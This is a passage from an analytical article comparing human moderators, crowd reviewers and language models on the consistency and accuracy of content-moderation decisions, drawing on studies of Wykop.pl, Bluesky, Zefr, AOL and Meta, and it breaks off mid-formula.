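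None of these people enforced a platform's rules for a living. *BAN-PL* (Kołos, Okulska and colleagues, 2023) provides one of the few figures for people who do. Three trained moderators from Wykop.pl, a Polish site similar to Reddit, judged 134 tweets. Their kappa was 0.59, somewhat above the 0.46 that Sang and Stanton cite for expert moderators, but still below Krippendorff's minimum. All the tweets came from the "harmful" class of a research dataset, yet the moderators considered only about 40% of them offensive. They did not have the surrounding conversation, which they would normally see.

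In its daily work, Wykop.pl has five moderators judge each reported post independently and follows the majority. The company told the researchers that three-to-two splits are rare. Agreement was lower in the experiment, but the two findings are compatible because about half of reported posts break no rule and many reports are presumably easy to judge.

An average can also hide large differences between individuals. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people labelled TikTok content for hostility to immigrants. Their overall alpha in the pilot was 0.49, but kappa between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.74. One person labelled 34–37% of items hostile, while the others labelled 16–29% hostile. If a platform assigned posts to these six at random, a post's chance of removal would depend noticeably on who reviewed it.

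People agree more when they have better instructions, as Röttger and colleagues found with their detailed guidelines. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), people judged Arabic Facebook posts once by Facebook's written standards and once by personal opinion, and kappa was 0.52 for the written standards and 0.37 for personal opinion. In *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), one group of raters answered a single yes-or-no question based on the definition in Maltese criminal law. Another group answered a series of smaller questions, such as whether a comment was negative, targeted a minority or contained a threat, and the researchers derived a yes-or-no answer from the series. Kappa was 0.54 for the single question and 0.69 for the series, but there were only 24 raters across both groups.

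Practice may also help raters agree. The Myanmar raters in the *Context Experts* study worked in pairs on the same posts, and their agreement rose from 69% to 93% by the fourth round. Because this is percent agreement, a round with fewer hateful posts would also have raised it.

A kappa of 0.3 or 0.5 therefore partly reflects the instructions and training that people received. Comparing a model that has the full rulebook with crowd reviewers who have one sentence of instructions would be unfair.

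### The same person twice

Some disagreement between two people comes from each person's own inconsistency rather than a difference of opinion. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 crowd workers whether each of 50 comments was offensive, then asked them again two weeks later. Earlier raters had disagreed about these comments. On average, the workers gave the same answer both times in 74.4% of cases, while two different workers agreed in 68.3% of cases.

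Two workers disagreed about a comment 31.7% of the time, and one worker disagreed with his own judgment from two weeks earlier 25.6% of the time. If all the workers held the same underlying view of each comment and departed from it at random, equally often, these two rates would be the same. Random inconsistency alone could therefore account for about four-fifths of the disagreement between people on these comments, which leaves less room for settled differences of opinion than one might expect.

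That estimate comes from a small group of paid volunteers, some of whom may have been careless, but it fits other evidence. An earlier hate speech study by some of the same researchers found that raters agreed with their own earlier judgments 74.5% of the time over a similar interval. Gordon and colleagues' raters did so slightly less often than that when the vote was close.

Little is known about whether trained moderators are more consistent than crowd workers. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported whether people judged the same item the same way twice. Over half of those were about machine translation. Moderators with a detailed rulebook probably contradict themselves less than crowd workers do, but a long shift could make them less consistent.

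### How stable models are

Models can change their answers too. Their output involves some chance, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model is supposed to pick its most likely answer every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models grade the same material repeatedly. Their verdicts flipped about 13–14% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 2.8% and 7.9% of the time at 0. The remaining variation probably comes from how the company's servers process requests. That study tested general grading, but *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested moderation. It ran five small open models with three different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's chance choices), and their error rates barely changed.

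In one study, models' decisions depended little on how the platform wrote its policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models four versions of the social network Bluesky's policy. The shortest contained only the names and definitions of the forbidden categories, and the longest added the principles behind them and detailed rules with exceptions. Between 95% and 96% of decisions stayed the same from version to version.

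This apparent stability has the same weakness as raw agreement. Only 2.7% of the random posts broke a rule, and the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. As an invented example, suppose a model flags 80 posts out of 1,000 under the short policy and only 40 of those same posts under the long one. It has kept 96% of its decisions, but the change in wording reversed its decision on half of the posts it had flagged.

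Different models can disagree sharply about the same text. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated over 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups of people with stock phrases, most of them hateful, and scored the sentences with seven systems. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation tool.

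Those averages exaggerate the practical disagreement, because the systems don't share a scale. Mistral's tool flagged text that scored above about 0.63, while OpenAI's flagged text above about 0.40, so a lower score from OpenAI could still lead to the same decision. Other differences were too large to be explained by the scales. When a sentence praised a group but referred to it by a racial slur for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's tool gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Apparently Claude treated the slur as hateful in itself, while OpenAI's tool gave more weight to the praise. People disagree about that too, and Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, which might have settled the question.

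Newer models that receive a written rule seem to agree with each other much more. To check the labels in his benchmark, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 150 items under the original datasets' policies. Their kappa was 0.92, far above the usual figures for people. But the items came from published test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and many were probably clearer than a real borderline case.

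On real posts, the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.78 for agreement on content that Bluesky had already moderated, and higher elsewhere. The two people who labelled the benchmark scored 0.81. These scores are not directly comparable, because Majumdar and colleagues used Cohen's kappa for the people and Gwet's AC1 for the models. The two measures can differ widely when violations are rare. The two reviewers who agreed on 88% of posts have a kappa of 0.33 and an AC1 of 0.85.

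When Gemma and Qwen disagreed, they also tended to cite different parts of the policy. For instance, Gemma would label a post rude and cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen would label it safe and cite an exception. Two human moderators applying the same policy might well disagree in the same way.

### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

With the older classifiers, disagreement could have a much more trivial source. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set some of the model's initial values and the order in which it saw the examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published reference model. For 34% of the test sentences, including some on which human raters had been unanimous, at least two of the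 35 versions disagreed.

The 34% figure includes every sentence on which at least one of the 35 versions disagreed with the others, so adding more versions can only raise it. On average, any two versions disagreed on 8.3% of sentences, which is a better estimate of how many decisions would change if a company retrained its classifier once. The test sentences were also hard for this type of model. The reference classifier was right about 83% of the time on one dataset but only 58–68% of the time on the other three, so the classifiers were often close to guessing.

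Even so, 8.3% of decisions on a large platform is a lot of posts, and the users affected could never learn that a different seed would have spared them. Gomez and colleagues compare the classifier to a judge who decides some cases by tossing a coin. The comparison is unfair to the classifier in one respect, because the chance enters during training, and the version a company chooses then treats identical posts identically. It fits the crowd workers better, since they changed a quarter of their answers in two weeks.

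### When the criterion changes

A good moderator's decisions should change when a rule's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. Consistency alone is not enough, because a reviewer who removed every post or ignored the rule altogether would also be perfectly consistent.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested whether models judge content by the criterion they are given. They wrote separate criteria for offensive wording, harmful intent and practical help with causing harm. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged texts from four datasets under one criterion at a time. In one example, a user asks a chatbot how to kill someone and get away with it. The message shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it is unsafe under the intent criterion and safe under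 the practical help criterion. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models tested, called it unsafe under both.

Across all the texts for which these two criteria called for different answers, the models got both answers right only 6–53% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. On conversations between users and chatbots, all four models did worse than that, at 6–17%. A model can only score that far below chance by repeating the same kind of mistake. The models usually seem to have given a single verdict based on how harmful a text felt, whichever criterion they were supposed to apply.

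The correct answers in this study came from GPT-4.1, which scored each text on six features, such as how specific its instructions were. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into a label for each criterion. Five people with backgrounds in language technology checked 200 examples, and their majority view matched the labels 84% of the time for intent and 98% for practical help. Even a perfect model would therefore have lost some points to faulty labels, but these are unlikely to explain a score of 6%. The models tested were also behind the best available by late 2026. Individual people agreed with each other only 71% of the time about intent, and the study did not score them on the paired test. It therefore does not show that people would switch between criteria more reliably than the models did.

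The result casts doubt on the claim that a platform can change a language model's behaviour by editing the rule. If the model has learned a strong general standard of harm, it may keep applying that standard after the edit, and the platform may be wrongly reassured by how stable its decisions are.

### Scattered and repeated errors

Hu's benchmark shows that stable decisions are weak evidence of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items, and OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones, yet both made almost exactly the same decisions whatever the random seed. Running them again would not have revealed these errors. Both are small models and are unsuitable as moderators without further training.

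A second human reader can reveal a mistake if people's mistakes fall at least partly on different posts. Suppose each reviewer is wrong on 20% of some type of post and the platform follows the majority. The table shows the error rate in three situations. In the first, reviewers' errors are independent. In the second, all reviewers get the same 10% of posts wrong, perhaps because none knows a slang term, and their remaining errors are independent. In the third, one model gives the same answer every time.

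| Number of decisions on each post | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | One model, repeated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |

Real reviewers are probably closest to the middle situation, because they work from the same guidelines and may share a language and a trainer. Wykop.pl's five-person votes can remove errors that its moderators make independently, but not errors they share. The site also sends appeals only to moderators who took no part in the first decision, which is sensible for the same reason.

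A platform could try to scatter machine errors by combining different models, but this works only if the models fail on different posts. Hu's check of his labels gives some reason to doubt that they do. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other (kappa 0.92) slightly more than either agreed with the dataset labels (0.89 and 0.87). On a balanced set, those kappas imply that both models disagreed with the label on about six of the 150 items (4%). If their disagreements with the labels had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The labels may have been wrong on those six items, but if they were right, the second model would have agreed with the first one's mistakes.

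### Whether consistency is worth having anyway

Consistency is still a good reason to prefer one reviewer over another. Two users who post the same joke should get the same decision, and people can only follow a rule if they can predict how the platform will apply it. Fasching and Lelkes argue that when different systems give different outcomes for the same content, moderation looks arbitrary and loses legitimacy. Consistency matters most when two answers are both defensible, as with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, because the platform's main duty is then to pick one and keep to it. Consistent mistakes are also easier to fix, since a single correction to the model can apply to every later post, whereas retraining hundreds of moderators is slow and may not work.

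The main objection is that a model's errors can fall repeatedly on the same users. If 1,000 users each post ten harmless jokes and human reviewers wrongly remove 20% of the jokes at random, most users lose one, two or three, and practically nobody loses all ten. If a model also wrongly removes 20%, but its errors all fall on a style of humour that 200 of the users share, those 200 lose every joke they post and the other 800 lose none, even though the model has applied its rule with perfect consistency. Those 200 users cannot get a better result by posting again, or by moving to another platform that has bought the same model. Gomez and colleagues borrow the term "algorithmic leviathan" for a system that controls people's freedoms on this scale. The users who lose out are harmed whether or not they tend to belong to particular social groups.

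Consistent mistakes also help people who want to break the rules. Someone who finds a coded threat that the model lets through can keep using it, whereas human reviewers might remove any new post that contains it.

The ease of correcting a model helps a platform only if it notices the mistake. When moderators split three to two on a post, the platform can see that the rule may be unclear. A single model can make the same error on every similar post without any such disagreement, so the platform has to hear about the error from users or have someone check a sample of the decisions.

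## Accuracy of trained moderators and models on the same content

OpenAI proposed GPT-4 as a moderator in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023). It had found the model about as good as lightly trained people but worse than well-trained ones in every area tested, according to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*. In *Watch Your Language* (2024), Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric gave the older GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities. In the median community, the model matched the moderators' decisions on 64% of comments.

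Both models are long obsolete, but OpenAI's advice that people should concentrate on "complex edge cases" is still common. This advice assumes the second premise of the argument for human review, that people reach better answers more often than models do. Testing that premise requires people and models to judge the same content, and few public studies have done this with professional moderators.

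### Professional reviewers and models on 1,500 videos

The most direct comparison is *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Zefr, which helps advertisers keep their adverts away from unsuitable videos. The study used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, about a third of them in English, with 500 for each of three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which alcohol brands, for example, need to avoid. Professional reviewers watched up to a minute of each video and decided that 823 belonged in the category.

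Six models received each video's title, description, thumbnail and transcript. The Gemini models also received the video, while the GPT and Llama models received still frames. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single yes put the video in the category.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
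| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

If these rates held for all 1,500 videos, people wrongly flagged about 13 and missed about 25, while Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 154 and missed about 19. Gemini did worse than people only because of its false alarms. GPT-4o's main problem was instead missed videos, including 36% of those showing death, injury or conflict, perhaps partly because it saw only still frames.

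The moderators cost about 65 cents a video and Flash-Lite less than 2 cents. By the same estimate, Flash-Lite made about 118 more mistakes than the moderators, so human review cost roughly $8 for each mistake it avoided. A platform might pay that to avoid wrongly disabling someone's account, but not to avoid a mistake on a post that ten people will see.

The comparison favours people because the models were scored against the reviewers' labels, while the reviewers were scored by a senior colleague who checked a sample of their decisions. Someone checking an existing label will probably let it stand if it is defensible, whereas a model that gave the other defensible answer was marked wrong. The reviewers' scores imply a kappa of about 0.95 between them and the colleague. The Wykop.pl moderators, who judged tweets independently, reached only 0.59, although judging whether a tweet is offensive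 is also harder than judging whether a video shows alcohol.

This bias probably does not explain the whole gap, since some of the models' mistakes were obvious. All six put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction under drugs, alcohol and tobacco. Two did the same with a video about a lawn-care company because its title was "grass dealer". Human reviewers also made mistakes. One did not count a clip about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as showing death or injury, and the senior colleague corrected the label to the one all six models had given.

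Levi and colleagues conclude that people are better, particularly in "complex or nuanced classifications", but they report no separate score for such cases. If anything, their examples suggest that people have the advantage in easy cases, since a lawn-care advert is not borderline to anyone who watches it. Companies have since replaced the tested models several times, and newer ones probably avoid many of these mistakes. The study comes from a firm that sells this kind of service, and it measures what advertisers prefer to avoid, including much that no platform forbids.

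### Newer models on Bluesky posts

ModerationBench, which Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026, tests more recent models against a real platform's policy. It has four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts. The first is a random sample. The second contains posts that Bluesky had already labelled as, for example, pornographic, rude or threatening, and the third contains the unlabelled posts most similar to those. The fourth comes from verified organisations and should be harmless. Two of the researchers labelled every post and a third settled their disagreements, but none of the three was a professional moderator.

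The table gives F1 scores for models that had the full written policy. The last column shows the score for flagging every post.

| Posts | Harmful, according to researchers | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.6 | Gemma 4 | Bluesky's own system | Flag everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Already labelled | 83.7% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
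| Similar but unlabelled | 34.6% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.51 |

None of these models flagged any of the posts from verified organisations.

On random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored nearly three times as high as Bluesky's system. This does not show that it judges better than Bluesky's moderators, who handle rudeness, intolerance and threats while software handles most of the rest. A harmful post without a label counts as Bluesky's mistake even if no moderator saw it, so Bluesky's score of 0.22 may largely reflect which posts reach a person. The published recall figures are consistent with a total of only 24 harmful posts, of which Gemini found 16, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 82%.

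The 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled is barely better than the 0.91 that flagging everything would score. The researchers thought Bluesky had wrongly labelled about 16% of these posts, and Gemini's precision and recall imply that its labels matched Bluesky's on about two-thirds of that group. Some of those posts may be borderline, in which case counting every match as an error is too harsh.

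The unlabelled lookalike posts are a better test because the harmful and harmless ones resemble each other. Gemini found 87% of the harmful posts, and 80% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Bluesky's score of zero on this set is meaningless because the set contains only posts that Bluesky had not labelled.

Majumdar and colleagues did not score people on the benchmark, but their figures give a rough estimate of human accuracy. If their kappa of 0.81 measures agreement on whether posts were safe or unsafe, the two researchers agreed on about 92% of the 4,000 posts. When they disagreed, a third researcher overruled one of them, so each matched the final label about 96% of the time on average. Gemini matched it about 93% of the time. The researchers did better by about three percentage points, but like Zefr's reviewers, they had helped set the labels they were scored against.

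### Written rules and past decisions

Moderators learn a policy partly from its text and partly from earlier cases, and Majumdar and colleagues tested both methods on models. Detailed written rules raised F1 on random posts by up to 25% compared with bare definitions. With the strongest models, the best set of examples (ten typical posts for each label plus ten safe ones) did about as well as the full rules. Gemini scored 0.59 with examples and 0.60 with rules, while GPT-5.6 scored 0.42 with examples and 0.41 with rules. But examples cost 2.7 times as much as rules with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6.

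Models did worse when the examples were the past violations most similar to the post under review, because they then flagged too much. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, got the opposite result with Jev, a model that reads instructions like a language model but returns a choice and a confidence score instead of text. They replaced the images in ModerationBench with written descriptions. Giving Jev the five most similar posts with their labels raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%.

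The mix of examples probably explains much of the difference. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models ten violations for each label but only ten safe posts in total, while Jev received safe examples whenever those were the closest matches. The same researchers also labeled Jev's examples and set the correct answers, an advantage that a platform with inconsistent past decisions would not have.

Llama Guard 4, a model trained to detect unsafe chatbot conversations, did worse than the general model it was built from. With the full policy, it scored 0.24 on the random Bluesky posts, while the general model scored 0.44. A platform that tested only Llama Guard 4 would have underestimated what AI could do.

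### Agreement with actual moderators

A smaller study, *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), compares models with decisions that Bluesky's human moderators probably made themselves. It uses 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random unlabelled ones. Two of the researchers and seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, judged each post using Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness.

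The models agreed with Bluesky on 84–91% of posts. Bluesky and the two researchers agreed with one another on 83–92%, so by this measure the models agreed with the moderators about as often as the researchers did. Most of the random posts were presumably easy to judge, which raises all these figures. A missing label also doesn't mean that someone reviewed the post and judged it polite.

When Chou and colleagues looked only at posts on which Bluesky and both researchers agreed, the models found 95–98% of the rude posts and correctly cleared 91–96% of the others. The models' lower overall agreement must therefore come largely from posts on which the people disagreed. A model that disagreed with Bluesky on those posts may have agreed with one or both of the researchers, and the study has no better standard for deciding who was right.

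The results were less even for intolerance and threats. Models almost never flagged harmless posts, but some missed more than a quarter of the violations. A company that chose a model based only on the rudeness results could end up with one that misses many threats.

Models do much worse at enforcing the rules of particular communities. Mazzoni and Failla report results for PluRule, a test built from pairs of Reddit comments in which one comment broke a community rule and the other did not. A program that approved everything would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 55% when given only the comment and 58% with the best selection of surrounding context. The test is strict because it counts removing the right comment under the wrong rule as a mistake. It also has no human score for comparison. Moderators supplied the answers, but another moderator from the same community might not match them all.

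Kumar and colleagues had found the same weakness earlier, and it varied widely between communities. GPT-3.5 matched moderators' decisions on 82% of comments in r/movies but only 38% in r/askscience, where it caught 11% of the comments that moderators had removed. Decisions in r/askscience often require knowledge of the subject, which GPT-3.5 may have lacked. Some of the errors may also reflect rule changes, because the comments dated from 2016–2017 and the researchers collected the rules years later.

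The same study gives a reason to distrust any single score, because GPT-3.5's results changed between its March and June 2023 versions. With the same instructions and comments, median recall fell from 63% to 40% while precision rose from 75% to 83%. A moderation team that had tested the March version would have been relying on a noticeably more lenient one by June.

### What Meta claims and what its staff report

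Meta has probably made much larger comparisons, but outsiders cannot check them. In 2025 it said that language models were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). In March 2026 Meta said that in early tests its newer systems had caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

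A later, broader claim is more modest. In tests since March, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the Financial Times's reporting. Both claims could be true. But if the 13% is an average over several kinds of content and the improvement on sexual solicitation is still near 60%, the average improvement on the other kinds must be below 13%, and the models are perhaps worse than people on some of them.

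In November, Meta employees gave Aisha Down of the Guardian a less flattering account. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which one of them described moderation as running on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees also said the AI systems often removed posts that should have stayed up and struggled with nuance, especially outside English. Meta replied with the same 13% and 10% figures and said users could appeal.

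The employees are well placed to see what goes wrong, particularly in cases that users or colleagues bring to them. But those cases are not a random sample, and they don't show whether human reviewers would have made fewer mistakes. Some employees may also fear for their jobs, though that would not make their examples wrong.

Public incidents are even harder to interpret. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes how Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a day of demonstrations in October. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of activity, then said that its security systems had reacted to an automated tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation involves a language model misjudging what a post meant. The case is evidence of poorly supervised automation, but provides little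 evidence about whether humans or models judge borderline posts better.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). These counts do not show how many takedowns were mistaken, and the group may have received more reports as it became better known.

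Meta could settle some of this by publishing its tests. It has not disclosed how it chose the content, who decided the correct answers or how many cases were borderline. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If those reviewers set the correct answers, the models presumably outperformed ordinary moderators, such as contractors working through a queue. The tests would then not show that models can outperform specialists.

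The size of the improvement is also unclear. Making 13% fewer mistakes would lower a human error rate of 2% to 1.74%, or a rate of 30% to 26.1%. Meta also hasn't explained whether "mistakes" includes missed violations or only false removals.

### How an average can hide the hard cases

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints may both be accurate. Suppose a test contains 10,000 posts, 500 of them borderline, and specialists with full context have determined the right answer for each post. The error rates below are invented.

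| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 9,500 easy posts | 475 (5%) | 332 (3.5%) |
| 500 borderline posts | 125 (25%) | 190 (38%) |
| All 10,000 posts | 600 (6%) | 522 (5.2%) |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but about 50% more on the borderline posts. A manager who looked at the total would therefore see an improvement, even if an employee who dealt mainly with difficult complaints saw it doing badly.

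The result also depends on the mix of posts. With the same error rates, people would make fewer mistakes overall than the model if borderline posts made up more than about a tenth of the test. A company could therefore reverse the result by testing on the posts that reach human reviewers instead of on everything users upload.

Jev was much less accurate on the ModerationBench posts about which it was less confident. It was right on 86.7% of posts overall and on 94.3% of the roughly 72% about which it was most confident, which leaves an accuracy of about 67% on the rest. People might not have found those same posts difficult, and nobody measured human accuracy on them. The models in *The Gray Area* likewise did worse on disputed Reddit comments. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that even systems with reasonable average accuracy in recognising reclaimed slurs tended to treat them as hateful.

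Another of Meta's figures includes a much larger share of easy cases. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reports that its wrongful removals in a quarter came to less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, a total in the hundreds of billions. Nearly all of that content was never at risk of removal. If the total was 200 billion, the figure would allow for almost 200 million wrongful removals in three months. It also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong.

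Publishing a separate score for borderline cases would help, but someone would still have to decide the correct answers. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about posts that Bluesky had already labelled, two of the ModerationBench researchers tried to judge which model had made the better decision, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). A company could avoid part of this difficulty by testing people and models on cases where missing context later came to light. For example, if an account's history showed that its owner had posted the recruitment still as a joke, the company could ask moderators and models who had not seen that history to judge the post without it, then again with it. This would show whether people or models guess better without context, and which make better use of it.

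## What crowds of ordinary reviewers add

A platform can ask several crowd reviewers about the same post and take a vote, instead of relying on one moderator or one model. Each reviewer may be less reliable than a trained moderator, but under the right conditions the group is more accurate than any of its members.

### When a vote beats one opinion

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out those conditions in 1785. Suppose a post has a right answer and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding it, independently of the others. A majority of five is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

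10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

With 25 reviewers, the majority is right about 85% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. But if each reviewer is right only 40% of the time, adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate. It is right 32% of the time with five reviewers and only 15% with 25.

Most people are right about posts more often than they are wrong, but they can be mostly wrong about one kind of post, such as those using slang they don't know. Reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even people who vote in secret and never speak to each other share a language, the same evidence and similar habits of thought, so their errors are not independent. In a more recent version of the jury theorem, which allows for cases that mislead most people, larger groups still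 do better on average, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of cases that are not misleading.

Suppose each reviewer is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of posts, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which contain a coded phrase that most reviewers misread. Each reviewer is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Reviewers voting | Ordinary posts | Misleading posts | All posts |
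|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 84% | 6% | 68% |
| 25 | 98% | Under 0.1% | 79% |

The larger crowd is more accurate overall, even though it gets nearly every misleading post wrong. Its overall accuracy will not exceed 80%, however many people the platform adds. If many borderline cases are misleading, a large crowd could do worse on them than a single reviewer picked at random.

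Adding voters can also make a majority vote less accurate if they know much less than the people already voting. A specialist who is right 85% of the time is about as accurate as the majority vote of 25 independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time. If the platform gave her one vote alongside four of those reviewers, the majority would be right only 77% of the time, so it would do better to let her decide alone.

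### Users, moderators and AI on ten AOL comments

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared a crowd with professional moderators and an AI system on real comments from the news site AOL. OpenWeb, the company that runs AOL's comment sections, asked registered users whether each comment should stay up, and 863 answered. The analysis covers ten comments, two each for violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private information), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. One paid moderator, trained by OpenWeb, had already made the final decision on each comment.

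| | Would publish | Agreement with users | Kappa with users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Users | 66% | | |
| AI system | 70% | 65% | 0.19 |
| Professional moderators | 50% | 54% | 0.09 |

Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the AI, 118 agreed more often with the moderators and 222 agreed equally with both. But both kappas are low, and much of the AI's lead comes from its leniency. Because users and the AI both published most comments, they would have agreed 56% of the time by chance, compared with 50% for users and moderators. A program that published all ten comments would have agreed with users 66% of the time, slightly more often than the AI did.

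The AI and the moderators disagreed on four of the ten comments, including both examples of hate speech. In three of the four, the AI favoured publishing the comment, the moderator blocked it, and most users agreed with the AI. The fourth was a hate speech comment that the AI held back and the moderator approved, and users split almost exactly in half over it.

Those first three comments account for almost all of the difference between the AI and the moderators. One was a doxxing comment that 78% of users would have published. If the moderator had approved it, the AI's lead would have shrunk by more than half. The large number of users makes the result precise for these ten comments, but ten are too few to show how the three would compare on other comments.

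If OpenWeb had let a majority of the users decide, it would have published nine of the ten comments. The majority's decisions would have matched the moderators' on four comments and the AI's on six.

The conditions were also unusual. Users saw only the comment's text, without the thread, the article or the commenter's name. For the comments in the data, the AI decided only whether each one went live before a moderator checked it ("publish") or waited for approval. The data exclude comments that the AI filtered out before any moderator saw them. OpenWeb's system drew on several signals, including Google's Perspective API, so the result may not apply to a language-model moderator.

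Even a larger study of this kind would not show that the AI was more accurate than the moderators. OpenWeb asked users what it should do with each comment, whereas moderators had to apply its rules and manage legal and commercial risks. Of the reasons users gave for publishing a comment, 38% were that it was not toxic and 35% were that it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. Users who gave the second reason may have read the comment the same way the moderator did but been willing to tolerate more toxicity. Barnoy therefore treats neither the users nor the moderators as the correct standard.

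Condorcet's theorem cannot settle the matter, because it applies only to a single question with a right answer. If the question is whether OpenWeb's rules forbid the doxxing comment, and they do, then 78% of users were wrong, and asking more of them would only have made the wrong verdict more certain. The same 78% does answer the question of what AOL's readers will tolerate, and crowds are a much better source for that question than for the first.

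### Crowds and models on chatbot conversations

Companies also use crowd reviewers to judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe answers. One part covers 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India. Some conversations are very mild. In one that *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, a user says they are fine and the chatbot replies that the user doesn't have to talk to it.

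In the other part, 123 Americans of varied age, sex and ethnicity each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. Google's safety specialists also labelled the conversations, with one specialist deciding and five others checking. The crowd's majority disagreed with the specialists on 34% of conversations. The specialists judged 30% of all conversations unsafe that the crowd judged safe, and the reverse happened in 4%.

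As on AOL, the crowd was more lenient than the professionals. Part of the difference may come from the voting rule, since a conversation that 40% of people find unsafe counts as safe under a majority vote. A company that wanted stricter results could use the same votes and act whenever at least 30% objected.

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used the same 350 conversations to compare five models with 112 individual raters. It scored each model and rater by how closely their answers correlated with the share of all raters who called each conversation unsafe. The median rater scored 0.51 and GPT-4 scored 0.59, higher than about four-fifths of the individuals. Llama 3.1 405B did almost as well as GPT-4, but the other three models did no better than the median rater. The averaged answers of three randomly chosen raters scored 0.72.

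A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many people GPT-4 was worth. If ρ is the typical correlation between two raters, the average of *k* raters should correlate with the average of a very large group at:

r = √(*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ))

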